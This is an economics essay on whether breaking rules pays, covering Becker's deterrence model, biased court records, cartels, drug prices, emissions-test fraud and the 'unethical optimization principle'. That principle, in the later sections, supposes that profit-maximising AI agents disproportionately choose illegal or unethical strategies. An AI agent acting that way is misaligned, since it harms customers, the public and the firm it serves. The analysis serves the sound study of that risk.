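# Why the most profitable business options often break rules, and what that means for AI agents

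## How to tell whether breaking a rule pays

Economists and criminologists have long studied whether breaking the law is profitable, and for whom. A company can make money in thousands of ways, most of them lawful, but many people suspect that the most profitable ways are more likely than the rest to be illegal or unethical. This suspicion matters in practice now that companies use AI agents, programs that take actions over many steps, to look for profitable things to do. If the most profitable options tend to break rules, an agent that compares far more options than a manager could and picks the most profitable one will often break rules. Testing this suspicion requires knowing what rule-breakers gain, how often they get caught, and what they then lose.

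In New York City, for example, a delivery driver who finds no legal parking space can circle the block or double-park and risk a ticket. The city's Stipulated Fine Program lets delivery and service firms pay a reduced rate on many tickets if they give up their right to contest them. According to the New York City Department of Finance's *Annual Report of New York City Parking Tickets and Camera Violations* (2025), the 1,994 firms in the program paid $52.8 million for 729,267 tickets in fiscal year 2025. That is about $72 a ticket, or $750 a year for each number plate in the program. They paid about $73 for a double-parking ticket with a face value of $115. In 2019 the parcel company UPS paid around $23 million for 348,890 violations, according to FreightWaves' *New York City hit UPS with $23M in parking fines in 2019* (2020), which describes such fines as a cost of doing business.

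In a public comment on the New York City Department of Finance's *Stipulated Fine Program and Commercial Abatement Fine Program Rules* (2026), State Assemblyman Jeffrey Dinowitz asked the city to stop discounting fines for double parking. The city adopted the rules anyway, effective April 2026. It is hard to tell from a count of tickets whether parking illegally pays for the firms, because that also depends on the value of the time their drivers save and the number of illegal stops that draw no ticket.

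### Crime as a choice under risk

The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) set out the standard way to calculate whether breaking a rule pays. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from using his time and other resources in another way. In this model, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, and need not have unusual motives. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder. In his 1992 Nobel lecture, he recalled that it began when he weighed the chance of a ticket and the size of the fine against the price of a car park, and then parked illegally.

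In money terms the model comes down to one line:

net expected return = gross gain − (detection probability × penalty)

The gross gain is what the option earns before any penalty. The detection probability is the chance that somebody discovers the offence. If we assume, for simplicity, that discovery always leads to punishment, the expected penalty is the detection probability times the penalty.

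Suppose a firm can gain 100 by breaking a rule, the authorities have a 20% chance of ever catching it, and the fine is 150. The expected penalty is 20% of 150, or 30, so the firm comes out 70 ahead on average, even though the fine is 50% larger than the gain. To remove the incentive, the fine would have to be at least 500, which would raise the expected penalty to 100 and cancel the gain.

To deter an offence, the fine generally has to be at least the gain divided by the probability of detection. That means twice the gain if the authorities catch half of all offenders, and five times if they catch a fifth. If the fine is smaller, the expected penalty is less than the gross gain, which is called underdeterrence. An order to hand back the profit, which lawyers call disgorgement, is not enough by itself unless detection is certain. A firm with a 20% chance of having to return a gain of 100 still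 keeps 80 on average, and the offence would stop being profitable only if the firm also faced a fine of 400 when caught.

Legal scholars usually apply the multiplier to the harm an offence does, not to the offender's gain. Under what Craswell (2019), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls the multiplier principle, a violation with a one-in-four chance of punishment should carry a penalty of four times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, reason in the same way about the sums that American courts award on top of compensation. They would ordinarily allow these awards only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A penalty scaled to gain is meant to stop the offence altogether, whereas one scaled to harm lets an offence go ahead when the offender gains more from it than everyone else loses, as might be true of a quick stop in a no-parking zone.

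Craswell also argues that the multiplier is almost never strictly necessary, because other remedies, some of them smaller than the harm, can deter just as well. He is discussing how society can best design penalties. In the example, a flat fine of 150 still fails to deter the firm, which faces a yes-or-no choice and expects to net 70 by breaking the rule.

Governments often cannot set fines as high as deterrence requires. Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide (2023), in *Corporate criminals in a market context*, take it as given that, in practice, penalties are too low for the most profitable forms of corporate crime. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If the firm in the example is worth 300, it can pay only 300 of a 500 fine, so the expected penalty is at most 60.

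Becker's test also compares breaking the rule with the next best use of the same resources, which the one-line formula leaves out. Breaking a rule for a net return of 70 is a poor choice for a firm that could have earned 80 lawfully with the same staff and money. The fine of 500 is the right answer only if the gain of 100 means the extra profit over the best lawful alternative.

### Risk and delay

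The 70 is an average, but the firm ends up either 100 ahead or 50 behind, so the choice also depends on how its owner feels about risk. Becker's full expression for the value of an offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms and U the utility of a given sum to the offender. An owner with 500 who values every doubling of his wealth equally, a common way of modelling dislike of risk, would be deterred by a fine of about 360. An owner indifferent to risk would be deterred only by a fine of 500, and one who enjoys risk only by a larger fine.

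Whether catching more offenders deters better than punishing them harder also depends on their attitude to risk. A 20% chance of losing 150 and a 2% chance of losing 1,500 both cost 30 on average, but a cautious owner fears the 2% chance more, while a gambler fears the 20% chance more. Judges have often remarked that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and early estimates for seven serious felonies in American states mostly supported this. Becker inferred that offenders like risk, at least within the range of punishments they face. If so, they commit crimes for the sake of the gamble, even though at the margin they earn less from crime than they could from safer, lawful work.

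That inference is based on crimes such as burglary and car theft, and it may not apply to a company's board. Offenders with no taste for risk could also show the same pattern if they are impatient, because the last year of a long sentence is far in the future.

Delay generally helps the offender, because the gain tends to come at once and the penalty years later. If the firm can earn 10% a year on its money, a fine of 500 due in five years is equivalent to about 310 now. The expected penalty falls to 62, which makes the offence profitable again by 38, and the fine would have to rise to about 805 to cancel the gain. Becker valued a prison term the same way, as the discounted sum of lost earnings and lost freedom. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) notes that a deterrent penalty is especially hard to impose when misconduct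 goes undetected for years. When an offence runs for a long time, it also matters what period the detection probability covers. The 20% in the example covers the whole life of the offence, whereas a 20% chance each year would mean a 67% chance of detection over five years.

### Illegal and unethical

Companies risk fines, but customers, lenders and business partners can punish them too. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) calls a strategy unethical if there is a risk that people with a stake in the company will penalise it, for instance by fines or boycotts, once they understand what it did. One of the paper's examples is an insurer whose software sets a different price for each customer. There can be legitimate reasons for this, but the software may also learn to raise profits by exploiting customers' psychology or their reluctance to shop around. Customers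 who found out might well leave, whether or not any law forbids the practice.

This is an economist's definition, and under it a harmful practice that nobody would ever punish counts as ethical, which is not how most people use the word. The definition's advantage is that it counts the costs of a boycott and a fine together.

The term "rule-breaking option" covers both actions that are illegal and actions that customers, partners or the public would punish if they knew of them. Often a single act is both, but a courier who double-parks a van breaks the law and presumably loses few customers, while the insurer's pricing may be legal and still drive customers away. The odds of punishment also differ, because a prosecutor has to prove a case, while a customer can leave because of a news story. Even the economist Milton Friedman, in the 1970 essay that Admati and colleagues quote on managers'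 duty to make money, told managers to keep society's rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom".

"Illegal" covers more than "criminal". Auriol and colleagues explain that most countries treat corporate bribery as a crime but regulate competition between firms mainly through non-criminal law. Whether an offence is criminal affects the burden of proof and whether anyone risks prison. A criminal case can also shut a company out of public contracts and some investment funds. When economists assess deterrence, they generally add up all these losses and ignore the legal category.

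### Three claims about what pays

Someone who says that breaking the rules pays could mean any of these:

- The options with the highest returns are disproportionately rule-breaking.
- The average rule-breaking option earns more, after penalties, than the average lawful one.
- Offenders whom the authorities caught had made a profit all the same.

Rule-breaking options can be more common among the most profitable options than among all options, even if they are less profitable on average. Suppose a firm has 1,000 options, 50 of which break a rule, and five of those 50 are among the ten most profitable. A manager who picked at random from all the options would break a rule 5% of the time, while one who picked at random from the top ten would do so half the time. This holds however bad the other 45 rule-breaking options are. All returns in the table are net of penalties.

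| | In the top ten | All the others | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 lawful options | 5 that earn 200 each | 945 that earn 10 each | 11 |
| 50 rule-breaking options | 5 that earn 200 each | 45 that lose 40 each | −16 |

Rule-breaking is heavily over-represented among the most profitable options but is a losing proposition on average. The reverse is also possible. Suppose ten lawful options earn 200 each, the other 940 lawful options earn 10 each, and all 50 rule-breaking options earn a steady 20 each, as slightly padding invoices might. The rule-breaking options then earn more than the lawful average of 12, but none is in the top ten.

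Which of the two claims matters depends on who is choosing. A program that examines every option and takes the best one never picks any of the 45 losing options, while a person who commits whatever crime is at hand probably picks one of them. Evidence that the typical thief earns little is therefore weak evidence about what a thorough search for profit would find.

Beale and colleagues defend the claim about the best options. They measure it with an unethical odds ratio, which is the odds that the chosen option is unethical divided by the odds for an option picked at random. In the count above, the odds are even within the top ten and 1 to 19 overall, so the ratio is 19. They give a mathematical argument for why a search should raise the ratio. They rank options by apparent return, leaving out future penalties, so an option can rank first and still lose money when the penalty arrives.

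### Why records of caught offenders mislead

Most evidence on the profits of rule-breaking comes from detected cases. Suppose 100 firms all make the choice described earlier, with a gain of 100, a 20% chance of detection and a fine of 150. The authorities catch 20 firms, and each loses 50 overall. The other 80 keep their 100. Together the firms make 7,000, an average of 70 each, but a researcher who works from court files sees only the 20 that lost money and could easily conclude that the offence does not pay.

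If offenders who were caught lost less than they gained, the offence was profitable whatever the chance of detection, because the expected penalty cannot be larger than the penalty itself. For example, a fine of 80 on a gain of 100 leaves a profit even if the authorities catch everyone. This holds only if the losses counted include legal costs and lost customers as well as the fine. If caught offenders lost more than they gained, we can't tell whether the offence pays without estimating how many others got away.

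Neither finding extends safely to rule-breaking in general, because detected offences differ from undetected ones. Large, long-running schemes leave more traces and give prosecutors more reason to act, so the gains in court files are probably bigger than usual. Schemes that collapsed early and earned nothing seldom lead to a case, and leaving them out makes rule-breaking look more lucrative than it is. The most careful offenders are also missing from court files, which has the opposite effect. Nobody knows how these errors balance, and most offences may go undetected. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies come to light.

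The method of detection skews the sample further. Competition authorities increasingly find cartels, groups of firms that agree not to compete, by offering a lower penalty to members that report themselves. When a cartel is very profitable for all its members, they have little reason to confess, so the authorities' files will under-represent such cartels. Even for detected cases, Auriol and colleagues, who gathered 50 cases of corporate liability from five European countries, found that the information needed for a thorough study of enforcement was not easily available.

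## Why forbidden acts are often profitable

Court records give a skewed picture of what rule-breaking earns, so it helps to ask why a forbidden act would earn more than a permitted one. Economic theory offers several reasons, some much stronger than others, and all of them concern the gross gain.

### The price of obeying a rule

A rule changes a firm's behaviour only where the firm would otherwise have broken it. A law against burning bread, for example, would change very little, because bakers already try not to burn it. If a rule does change the behaviour of a firm that cares only about profit, the forbidden act must have been more profitable than any lawful option.

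The same point follows from the firm's decision space, the set of all options it could choose from. A new rule removes some of those options, so it can't raise the highest profit available. If the most profitable option is still lawful, the firm loses nothing. If the rule forbids it, the firm has to choose another option that is no more profitable and usually less so.

Economists measure the cost of obeying a rule by its shadow price, the extra profit per unit a firm could make if the authorities loosened the rule slightly. Suppose a factory emits one tonne of a pollutant with every batch it makes. Each further batch earns less than the one before, because the factory has to pay overtime and lower its price, so a month's profit from q batches is 120q − q² dollars. With no rule, the factory makes 60 batches and earns $3,600. If the government caps emissions at 40 tonnes, the factory makes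 40 batches and earns $3,200. The slope of the profit formula is 120 − 2q, or 40 at the cap, so the shadow price is $40 a tonne.

| Monthly cap | Highest lawful profit | Shadow price per tonne | Gross gain from ignoring the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes | $2,000 | $80 | $1,600 |
| 40 tonnes | $3,200 | $40 | $400 |
| 50 tonnes | $3,500 | $20 | $100 |
| 60 tonnes or more | $3,600 | $0 | $0 |

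The tighter the cap, the more the factory gains by ignoring it. Small breaches earn the most per tonne. The first batch over the 40-tonne cap earns $39, while the factory's sixtieth batch earns only $1. If the factory faced an expected penalty of $20 for each excess tonne, it would therefore stop at 50 tonnes. To hold it at 40, a regulator who catches a fifth of breaches would have to fine it about $200 for each excess tonne.

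This reasoning shows only that a rule can't raise a firm's top profit. The rule may lower that profit very little or not at all, so this doesn't show that rule-breaking options make up much of the high-reward tail, the small share of options with the highest returns. The reasoning also assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. A cap on every factory in an industry would reduce supply and push up the price, which could make all the owners richer, much as a price-fixing cartel does.

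### Gains at other people's expense

People usually ask for a law against an act when someone profits from it and it harms others, so laws passed in response tend to forbid profitable acts. For example, a factory that dumps its waste into a river saves the disposal fee while people downstream bear the damage, and it saves the same amount whether the damage is slight or ruinous.

Misconduct can increase sales as well as cut costs, because customers often reward it. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) give three reasons for this in *The Morality of Markets*. The harm may fall on outsiders, as when a dictator buys weapons. Buyers may be short-sighted, as with patients whose doctors overprescribe opioids. Or the seller may have hidden a flaw from them.

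Bribery can profit both parties at a third party's expense. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) describes bribes paid for relief from taxes or tariffs. When an importer bribes a customs officer to waive a tariff larger than the bribe, both gain, and neither has any reason to tell the police. By contrast, an applicant who has to bribe an official for a permit he was already entitled to is worse off and may well complain. Bribes that cheat the treasury are therefore more profitable for the person who pays them, and probably harder to detect.

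Much of the law doesn't fit this pattern. Vandalism, drunken assault and driving with a broken tail light are illegal and usually earn the offender nothing. They lower the average return on rule-breaking but don't change the highest returns, like the 45 losing options in the earlier example. Other rules forbid acts that do little harm. Shleifer mentions the old norm against charging interest, which might have made sense a thousand years ago. Breaking that sort of rule can pay well because both parties gain from the deal.

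Auriol and colleagues also predict that governments will be lenient with companies whose offences cause harm abroad, because voters and workers at home share in the proceeds. In the European cases they reviewed, the location of the crime did affect the penalty.

### When rivals obey the law

Breaking a rule is most profitable when competitors follow it. Suppose the law makes every firm in an industry spend $20 a unit on safety, other costs come to $80, and competition holds the price at $105. An honest firm earns $5 a unit. A firm that secretly skips the safety spending earns $25, because the honest firms' costs keep the price at $105. If every firm skips it, the price falls to around $85 and each earns $5 again, while any firm that still obeyed the law would lose $15 a unit.

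Where the law bans a product outright, there are no honest sellers, and the price has to cover the costs and dangers of selling illegally. The amount by which a ban raises the price above what it would be in a legal market is called the prohibition premium. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) restates an explanation of this premium that Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman published in 1986. Drug dealers aim to make money, so they pass on to buyers whatever enforcement costs them. If the police seize a third of all shipments, traffickers have to send 1.5 kilos for every kilo that reaches a user. Dealers also want payment for the risk of prison or injury, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than builders who do similar work in safer places.

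By Caulkins and Reuter's figures, a courier company would charge less than $50 to carry a kilo of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami, while the price of a kilo of cocaine rose by about $13,500 between Colombia and Miami. Most of that increase covers costs. In their breakdown of the cost of supplying cocaine in 1990, the wholesale price in Colombia was 1% of the total, compensation for the risk of prison was 24%, and compensation for physical danger was 33%. They also describe smuggling as a competitive business, so the $13,500 is not monopoly profit. The smugglers who do unusually well are presumably those who mind prison less than their competitors or are better at avoiding it. Most people in the trade can therefore be poorly paid even though the gross gain is huge.

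The premium may also be smaller than it looks. *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (Miron, 2003) gave lower estimates than earlier work, putting cocaine at roughly two to four times its likely legal price and heroin at six to 19 times. Earlier writers had compared the street price with the price of the raw crop, but legal goods can have large markups by that measure too. Cocaine sold for 262 times the cost of the coca leaf in it, while a cup of hot chocolate in a Boston coffee bar sold for 441 times the farm price of its cocoa beans. Estimates of the premium depend heavily on which legal product is used as a model, and Miron thinks espresso is a reasonable one. Illegality also lowers some of the seller's costs, because illegal sellers escape taxes, safety rules and labour law, which Miron estimates account for about half the price of legal goods.

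Most of the premium seems to come from the ban and a modest amount of policing, and the American record gives little sign that tougher enforcement raises it further. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet the price had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) found that prohibition raises prices far above legal levels, but found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest or seizure raises them again. They had only a few studies to draw on, all with serious problems.

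### Copying and entry

Lawful profits attract imitators. When a café does well, other people see the queue, borrow from a bank and open next door, until none of the cafés earns more than its owner could make elsewhere. A successful smuggler hides his success and can't easily borrow to expand, and law-abiding people stay out of the business however well it pays. If lawful opportunities get copied faster, opportunities that most people refuse to take should be unusually common among the very profitable ones that remain.

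This is the least certain of the reasons, because it depends on how fast profits fade in lawful and unlawful trades, and smugglers' profits are hard to measure without published accounts. Some lawful profits last for decades. A drug company can sue anyone who copies its patented medicine, a protection cocaine dealers don't have. Plenty of people are also willing to enter crime. New smugglers compete away profits much as new cafés do, but they stop entering sooner, when the extra money only just makes up for the danger. A newcomer who dislikes prison as much as the average smuggler does then gains no more, after allowing for that danger, than he would in his next best job.

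### What honest dealing earns

Having fewer options can make a firm richer only if it changes how other people behave. It can do so because customers and employees respond to what they think a firm might do to them. A restaurant with its kitchen open to view can't serve old fish unnoticed, so it may fill more tables.

The same logic applies inside a company, where staff can usually save themselves effort by serving customers slightly worse, and the damage to the company's reputation comes slowly. Contracts do little to prevent this, because a manager would struggle to prove that the service was slightly poor. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) suggests that a firm can do better by treating good service as a value that nobody may trade off against profit. This loses the firm some money today but keeps its customers' trust.

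"The Value of Corporate Culture" tested whether firms with more integrity perform better, using surveys of employees at more than 1,000 American firms. Two questions asked, in effect, whether managers were honest and kept their word. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on integrity had profitability 0.09 standard deviations higher and a Tobin's Q (the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets) 0.19 standard deviations higher. Because happy employees might rate their firm highly on every question, the study also controlled for answers to unrelated ones, such as whether the workplace was physically safe, and the link held.

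About 70% of S&P 500 companies advertised integrity or respect on their websites, but these claims had no detectable link to performance.

These correlations are modest, and the causation could run the other way, since a prosperous firm can more easily keep its promises. The surveys also measured how employees saw their managers, and a company can treat its employees honourably and still pollute a river or fix prices. Even if integrity does raise profits, managers may undervalue it. Guiso and colleagues found that publicly listed companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private firms. One explanation they offer is that share prices are slow to reflect the benefits of integrity, so a chief executive focused on the current share price has reason to skimp on it.

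### Competition as a cause of misconduct

Competition should erode the profits from cheating, as in the example of the skipped safety spending, but it may also drive firms to cheat, even when their owners are not especially greedy. Shleifer assumes that business owners value ethical conduct but spend less on it when they are poorer. If one firm cuts its costs by hiring children, it can lower its prices, which reduces its rivals' incomes. The rivals are then less able to afford to hire only adults, and those with no profit to spare must hire children too or close.

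Shleifer tells similar stories about bribery, executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial ventures of universities. Some of these practices are legal but widely condemned. During a stock market bubble, a company that inflates its earnings can use its overpriced shares to buy competitors that report more honestly. An honest company may therefore not survive until investors learn the truth.

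Shleifer doesn't expect customers to stop this quickly, because most people want cheap shoes and don't care who made them. Moral pressure works better on a company like Nike, whose brand earns enough to pay for better behaviour. He still concludes that competition is probably good for ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer people pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through law enforcement. Their ethics also change, with more weight on cooperation and less on loyalty to the tribe. Shleifer argues from examples and doesn't measure any of these effects.

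Dewatripont and Tirole argue that fiercer competition doesn't always make firms behave worse. They agree that when competition gets fiercer, a firm that behaves well loses more sales to rivals that don't. But fiercer competition also cuts the profit on each sale, so a lost sale matters less relative to the owner's conscience. In their model the two effects cancel exactly if prices can move freely, owners care about harm in proportion to how much they sell, and the cost of behaving better also rises in proportion to sales. If a regulator fixes the price, the profit per sale can't fall, so only the first effect remains. Fiercer competition then makes conduct worse when customers like the misconduct and better when they dislike it.

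They also accept that very ethical suppliers may have to lower their standards when competition is intense. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) goes further and argues that competition lets less ethical suppliers drive the very ethical ones out of the market.

### Fixed prices and lenient garages

Vehicle emissions testing in New York State is close to the fixed-price case. The state licenses private garages to test cars and sets the fee, at the time about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price but can compete by passing cars that should fail. A mechanic can, for example, erase the fault codes in a car's computer before the test. This pleases the driver and helps the garage keep a customer whose servicing and repairs may be worth over $2,000 a year, while other people breathe the exhaust. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return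 to the same garage the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. It compared pass rates at facilities with different numbers of neighbours within 0.2 miles, controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the year and area. Each additional neighbour was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, that is about one in 80 of those that would otherwise have failed. Over the four years, the difference adds up to at least 39,000 extra passes.

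Nobody watched the mechanics cheat, so the case for fraud depends on which garages and cars show the effect of competition. The effect was absent at 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. It was strong for cars from before the 2001 model year, which were easier to pass by erasing codes because their testing rule was looser. It was close to zero for newer cars and for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all of this. Bennett and colleagues accept, though, that they can't prove causation, because the number of competitors near a garage isn't random.

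They also report that new garages responded most to competition. Each competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 points at established garages and by a further 0.22 points at new ones. But with no competitors nearby, a new garage's pass rate was 0.96 points lower than an established one's. On these figures, a new garage is more lenient than an established one only when each has at least five competitors that close, and the average was 1.6. Their description of new garages as leading a race to the bottom therefore overstates the result.

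The study doesn't show that leniency made garages more profitable. Passing a car that should fail inspection wins a customer's loyalty only if a nearby garage would have failed it. Where every garage is lenient, a garage has to be lenient just to keep its customers. Competition of this kind makes rule-breaking more common but less profitable.

In other markets, competition seems to restrain misconduct. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), firms that engage in misconduct later do worse in their product markets, but the effect is significant only when they face competitive pressure. Firms under such pressure also tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. The difference may be in what customers want. Drivers with dirty cars have no reason to leave a lenient garage, but customers who learn that a firm has been cheating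 them will want to leave, and they can do so only if another firm sells the same thing.

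## How searching for the best option favours rule-breaking

Even if breaking a rule raises the gross gain only modestly on average, searching for the best option can turn that into a large advantage, because groups that differ little on average can differ a lot at the extremes. Suppose two towns are the same size, and men average 175 cm in one and 178.5 cm in the other. If heights in both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 7 cm, the second town has about three times as many men over 189 cm and about seven times as many over 203 cm.

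Beale and colleagues apply this reasoning to profit-seeking software. Their "unethical optimization principle" holds that an AI that maximises risk-adjusted return is "disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy" unless its objective makes enough allowance for penalties. They call their model deliberately oversimplified.

### The penalty that the program leaves out

In 2018 a British newspaper reported that several car insurers quoted appreciably higher prices to a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than to one called John Smith, with all other details the same. Beale and colleagues use this case to illustrate the model. The insurer's decision space contains every possible way of turning a customer's details into a price. A program ranks these options by apparent return, A, and picks the highest. If the winning option discriminates by race, the insurer may later face fines,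 lawsuits and lost customers, which together cost C. The true return, T, is therefore:

T = A − C + Q

Q stands for all the other errors in the forecast, such as a wrong guess about how many drivers will accept a quote. C is zero for an option that nobody would punish. Every other option counts as rule-breaking, even if it is legal. C can be very large. By 2019 Western banks had paid about $276 billion in penalties for misconduct, including $62 billion for payment protection insurance.

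The share of all options that break a rule is η (eta), and the chance that the best-looking option does so is p. In these symbols the unethical odds ratio, Υ (upsilon), is:

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

When Υ is 10, the best-looking option breaks a rule 35% of the time if 5% of all options do, and 9% of the time if only 1% do.

Rearranging the first formula as A = (T − Q) + C shows why we should expect Υ to exceed one. If lawful and rule-breaking options are equally good after penalties, the rule-breaking ones must look better beforehand by exactly the penalty that the program leaves out. Beale and colleagues call this average advantage Δ (delta). Some hidden penalties are also much bigger than others, which under mild conditions makes the apparent returns of rule-breaking options more spread out. Their standard deviation is 1 + γ (gamma) times that of the lawful options, so a γ of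 0.2 means a spread 20% wider.

### How the largest of many numbers behaves

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many random numbers. If each option has a probability F(x) of earning less than x, then n independent options all earn less than x with probability F(x)^n. For example, if each of 1,000 independent options has a 99.9% chance of earning less than some high sum, the chance that at least one reaches it is 63%.

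The average of many random numbers tends to follow a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the numbers themselves. The maximum also tends to follow a standard distribution, and which one depends on how quickly the chance of a very high return falls as the return increases. If returns have thin tails, as in a bell curve, the best of many follows a Gumbel distribution. If they have fat tails, so that enormous returns are rare but not extremely rare, it follows a Fréchet distribution. If returns have a fixed ceiling, it follows a third distribution, and a large enough search will almost certainly pick a rule-breaking option if those options have the higher ceiling.

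With bell-shaped returns, the best return rises slowly as the number of options grows. The best of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. The best return also varies less from batch to batch, by about 0.35 standard deviations for batches of 1,000 and about 0.25 for batches of a million. A fixed advantage of half a standard deviation is therefore increasingly likely to determine which group contains the best option.

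The same effect appears in the tail of the distribution. If the two groups have the same spread, rule-breaking options are over-represented by a factor of e^(Δx − Δ²/2) at x standard deviations above the lawful average. With Δ at 0.5, this factor is about 4 at the typical level of the best of 1,000 options, and about 10 at that of the best of a million. The factor grows without limit as x increases, so Υ has no upper limit either.

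Υ levels off instead when returns follow a power law, the standard example of fat tails. The chance of earning more than x is then x^−ν, where a lower tail index ν (nu) means a fatter tail. If ν is 3, doubling the target cuts the number of options that reach it to an eighth, whether the target is 10 or 10,000. If rule-breaking also multiplies returns by 1.2 (γ = 0.2), the share of rule-breaking options that reach any given high target is 1.2³, or about 1.73, times the share of rule-following options that do. This factor doesn't depend on the target, so Υ settles at (1 + γ)^ν.

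A fixed advantage in the average hardly matters in this case. The best of 1,000 such returns is around 10 and the best of a million is around 100, with a scatter that grows in proportion, so an extra 0.5 soon becomes negligible. The limit can still be high if the tail is only moderately fat. With ν at 7, a spread 5% wider gives an Υ of 1.4, but a spread 50% wider gives 17.

### A worked example

Suppose 5% of a firm's options break a rule. The chance that the best-looking option is one of them is the chance that every lawful option returns less than the best rule-breaking one, averaged over the possible values of the best rule-breaking return. The table shows this chance when returns are independent and the program ignores penalties.

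| How rule-breaking options differ | Shape of returns | Best of 1,000 breaks a rule | Best of a million breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | Any | 5% | 5% |
| Average higher by half a standard deviation | Bell curve | 20% | 36% |
| Spread 20% wider | Bell curve | 20% | 71% |
| Average lower by half a standard deviation, spread 20% wider | Bell curve | 6% | 23% |
| Returns 20% larger | Power law, ν = 3 | 8% | 8% |

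When only the average differs, the chance that the best option breaks a rule rises slowly with the number of options, reaching one half at about a billion. Beale and colleagues advise regulators that if returns are not fat-tailed, the optimal strategies are likely to be unethical whatever the value of η. That is true as the number of options grows without limit, but in this example even a search through a million options usually ends in a lawful choice.

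A wider spread has a stronger effect and can outweigh a lower average. In the fourth row, rule-breaking options are worse on average, yet they make up nearly a quarter of the winners when the search covers a million options.

The shape of the tail of the return distribution matters at least as much. In simulations by Beale and colleagues, each search covered 10,000 options, 10% of them unethical. The unethical options had an average return half a unit higher than the ethical ones and a spread 20% wider. When returns followed a normal distribution, the best option was unethical 87% of the time. That figure fell to 50% with a slightly fatter tail (a Student t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom) and to 21% with a much fatter one (four degrees of freedom).

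### Estimating the penalty

A firm could have the program subtract the expected penalty from each option's return. This would bring the chance back to 5% if every estimate were exact and the options were equally good after penalties. But estimates of penalties are bound to contain errors, and errors don't cancel out in a search for the maximum.

Suppose returns are bell-shaped and the estimated penalties are right on average, with a typical error of half the standard deviation of returns. Lawful options carry no penalty, so these errors affect only the scores of rule-breaking options, which become about 12% more spread out. The program then picks a rule-breaking option 12% of the time when it searches 1,000 options and 36% of the time when it searches a million. A program that ignores an average penalty of half a standard deviation also picks one 36% of the time.

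The search favours options whose penalties the program has underestimated, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. A rule-breaking option that wins with a score of 5 is worth only 4 on average, while the best lawful option it beat is typically worth more than 4.7. The mistake therefore hurts the firm as well as the victims of the rule-breaking. To get back to 5% in a search of a million options, the firm would have to add a little over half a standard deviation to every estimated penalty, and the amount it should add rises with the number of options.

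This calculation assumes that the program's errors are independent. If the program misjudges the detection probability for all offences in the same direction, it underestimates or overestimates all the expected penalties together. If it overestimates them, it picks almost none of the offences. A firm could then avoid rule-breaking by luck, without being any better at estimating penalties.

### Weak points in the argument

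Beale and colleagues start by assuming that lawful and rule-breaking options have equal true returns. They therefore show that a search that leaves out penalties will tend to choose options that disappoint, not that breaking rules is more profitable. If rule-breaking options have bell-shaped returns and are also worse before penalties, Δ can be negative, and the search will then pick them less often than chance would unless their returns are more widely spread. But where there is underdeterrence, rule-breaking options keep some of their advantage after the expected penalty. A program that counted every penalty correctly would still favour them, and the firm would gain from that choice.

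The options are also hard to count, because most businesses have no natural list of them. A firm that writes down ten versions of each lawful plan and one of each unlawful plan makes η smaller without changing which plans are available. Beale and colleagues assume that there is some way of measuring the share. That is reasonable for an insurer's pricing formulas, which a computer can generate by a fixed procedure, but much less clearly so for "all the ways to make money".

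Similar options also tend to earn similar returns, so a million options may amount to far fewer independent ones. Beale and colleagues illustrate this with a line that joins 1,001 random heights, one at each whole number from 0 to 1,000. The line has infinitely many points, but high values two units apart are practically independent, so searching it is like searching between several hundred and a thousand separate options. They suggest measuring how often neighbouring options are extreme together to estimate the effective number. If a million pricing formulas are small variations on 1,000 ideas, the figure in the second row of the table is close to 20% rather than 36%.

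Similarity between ethical and unethical strategies can also make matters worse. The paper notes that one could presumably tweak any ethical strategy slightly to make it more profitable but unethical. For example, a courier can follow the best lawful route and also double-park. If every lawful plan has an unlawful version with a slightly higher apparent return, the option that looks best always breaks a rule, even if the advantage is only one cent, and no matter how fat the tails of the return distribution are.

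The largest uncertainty is how fat the tails are. Returns on new companies, films and medicines probably have fat tails, since a few hits earn much of the money, and in such markets the effect could be as small as the rise from 5% to 8% in the table. The limit (1 + γ)^ν also assumes that both groups have the same tail index. If they don't, the best option in a large enough search almost always comes from the group with the fatter tail. Beale and colleagues mention the case where that group is the unethical one. But lawful businesses can borrow, advertise and defend their patents in court, so the very largest returns may well be lawful. In that case Υ would fall towards zero as the search widened. The thin-tailed result is more likely to apply to insurance pricing, where no single formula can earn a thousand times more than the rest, than to the choice of what company to start.

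### Misconduct among top performers

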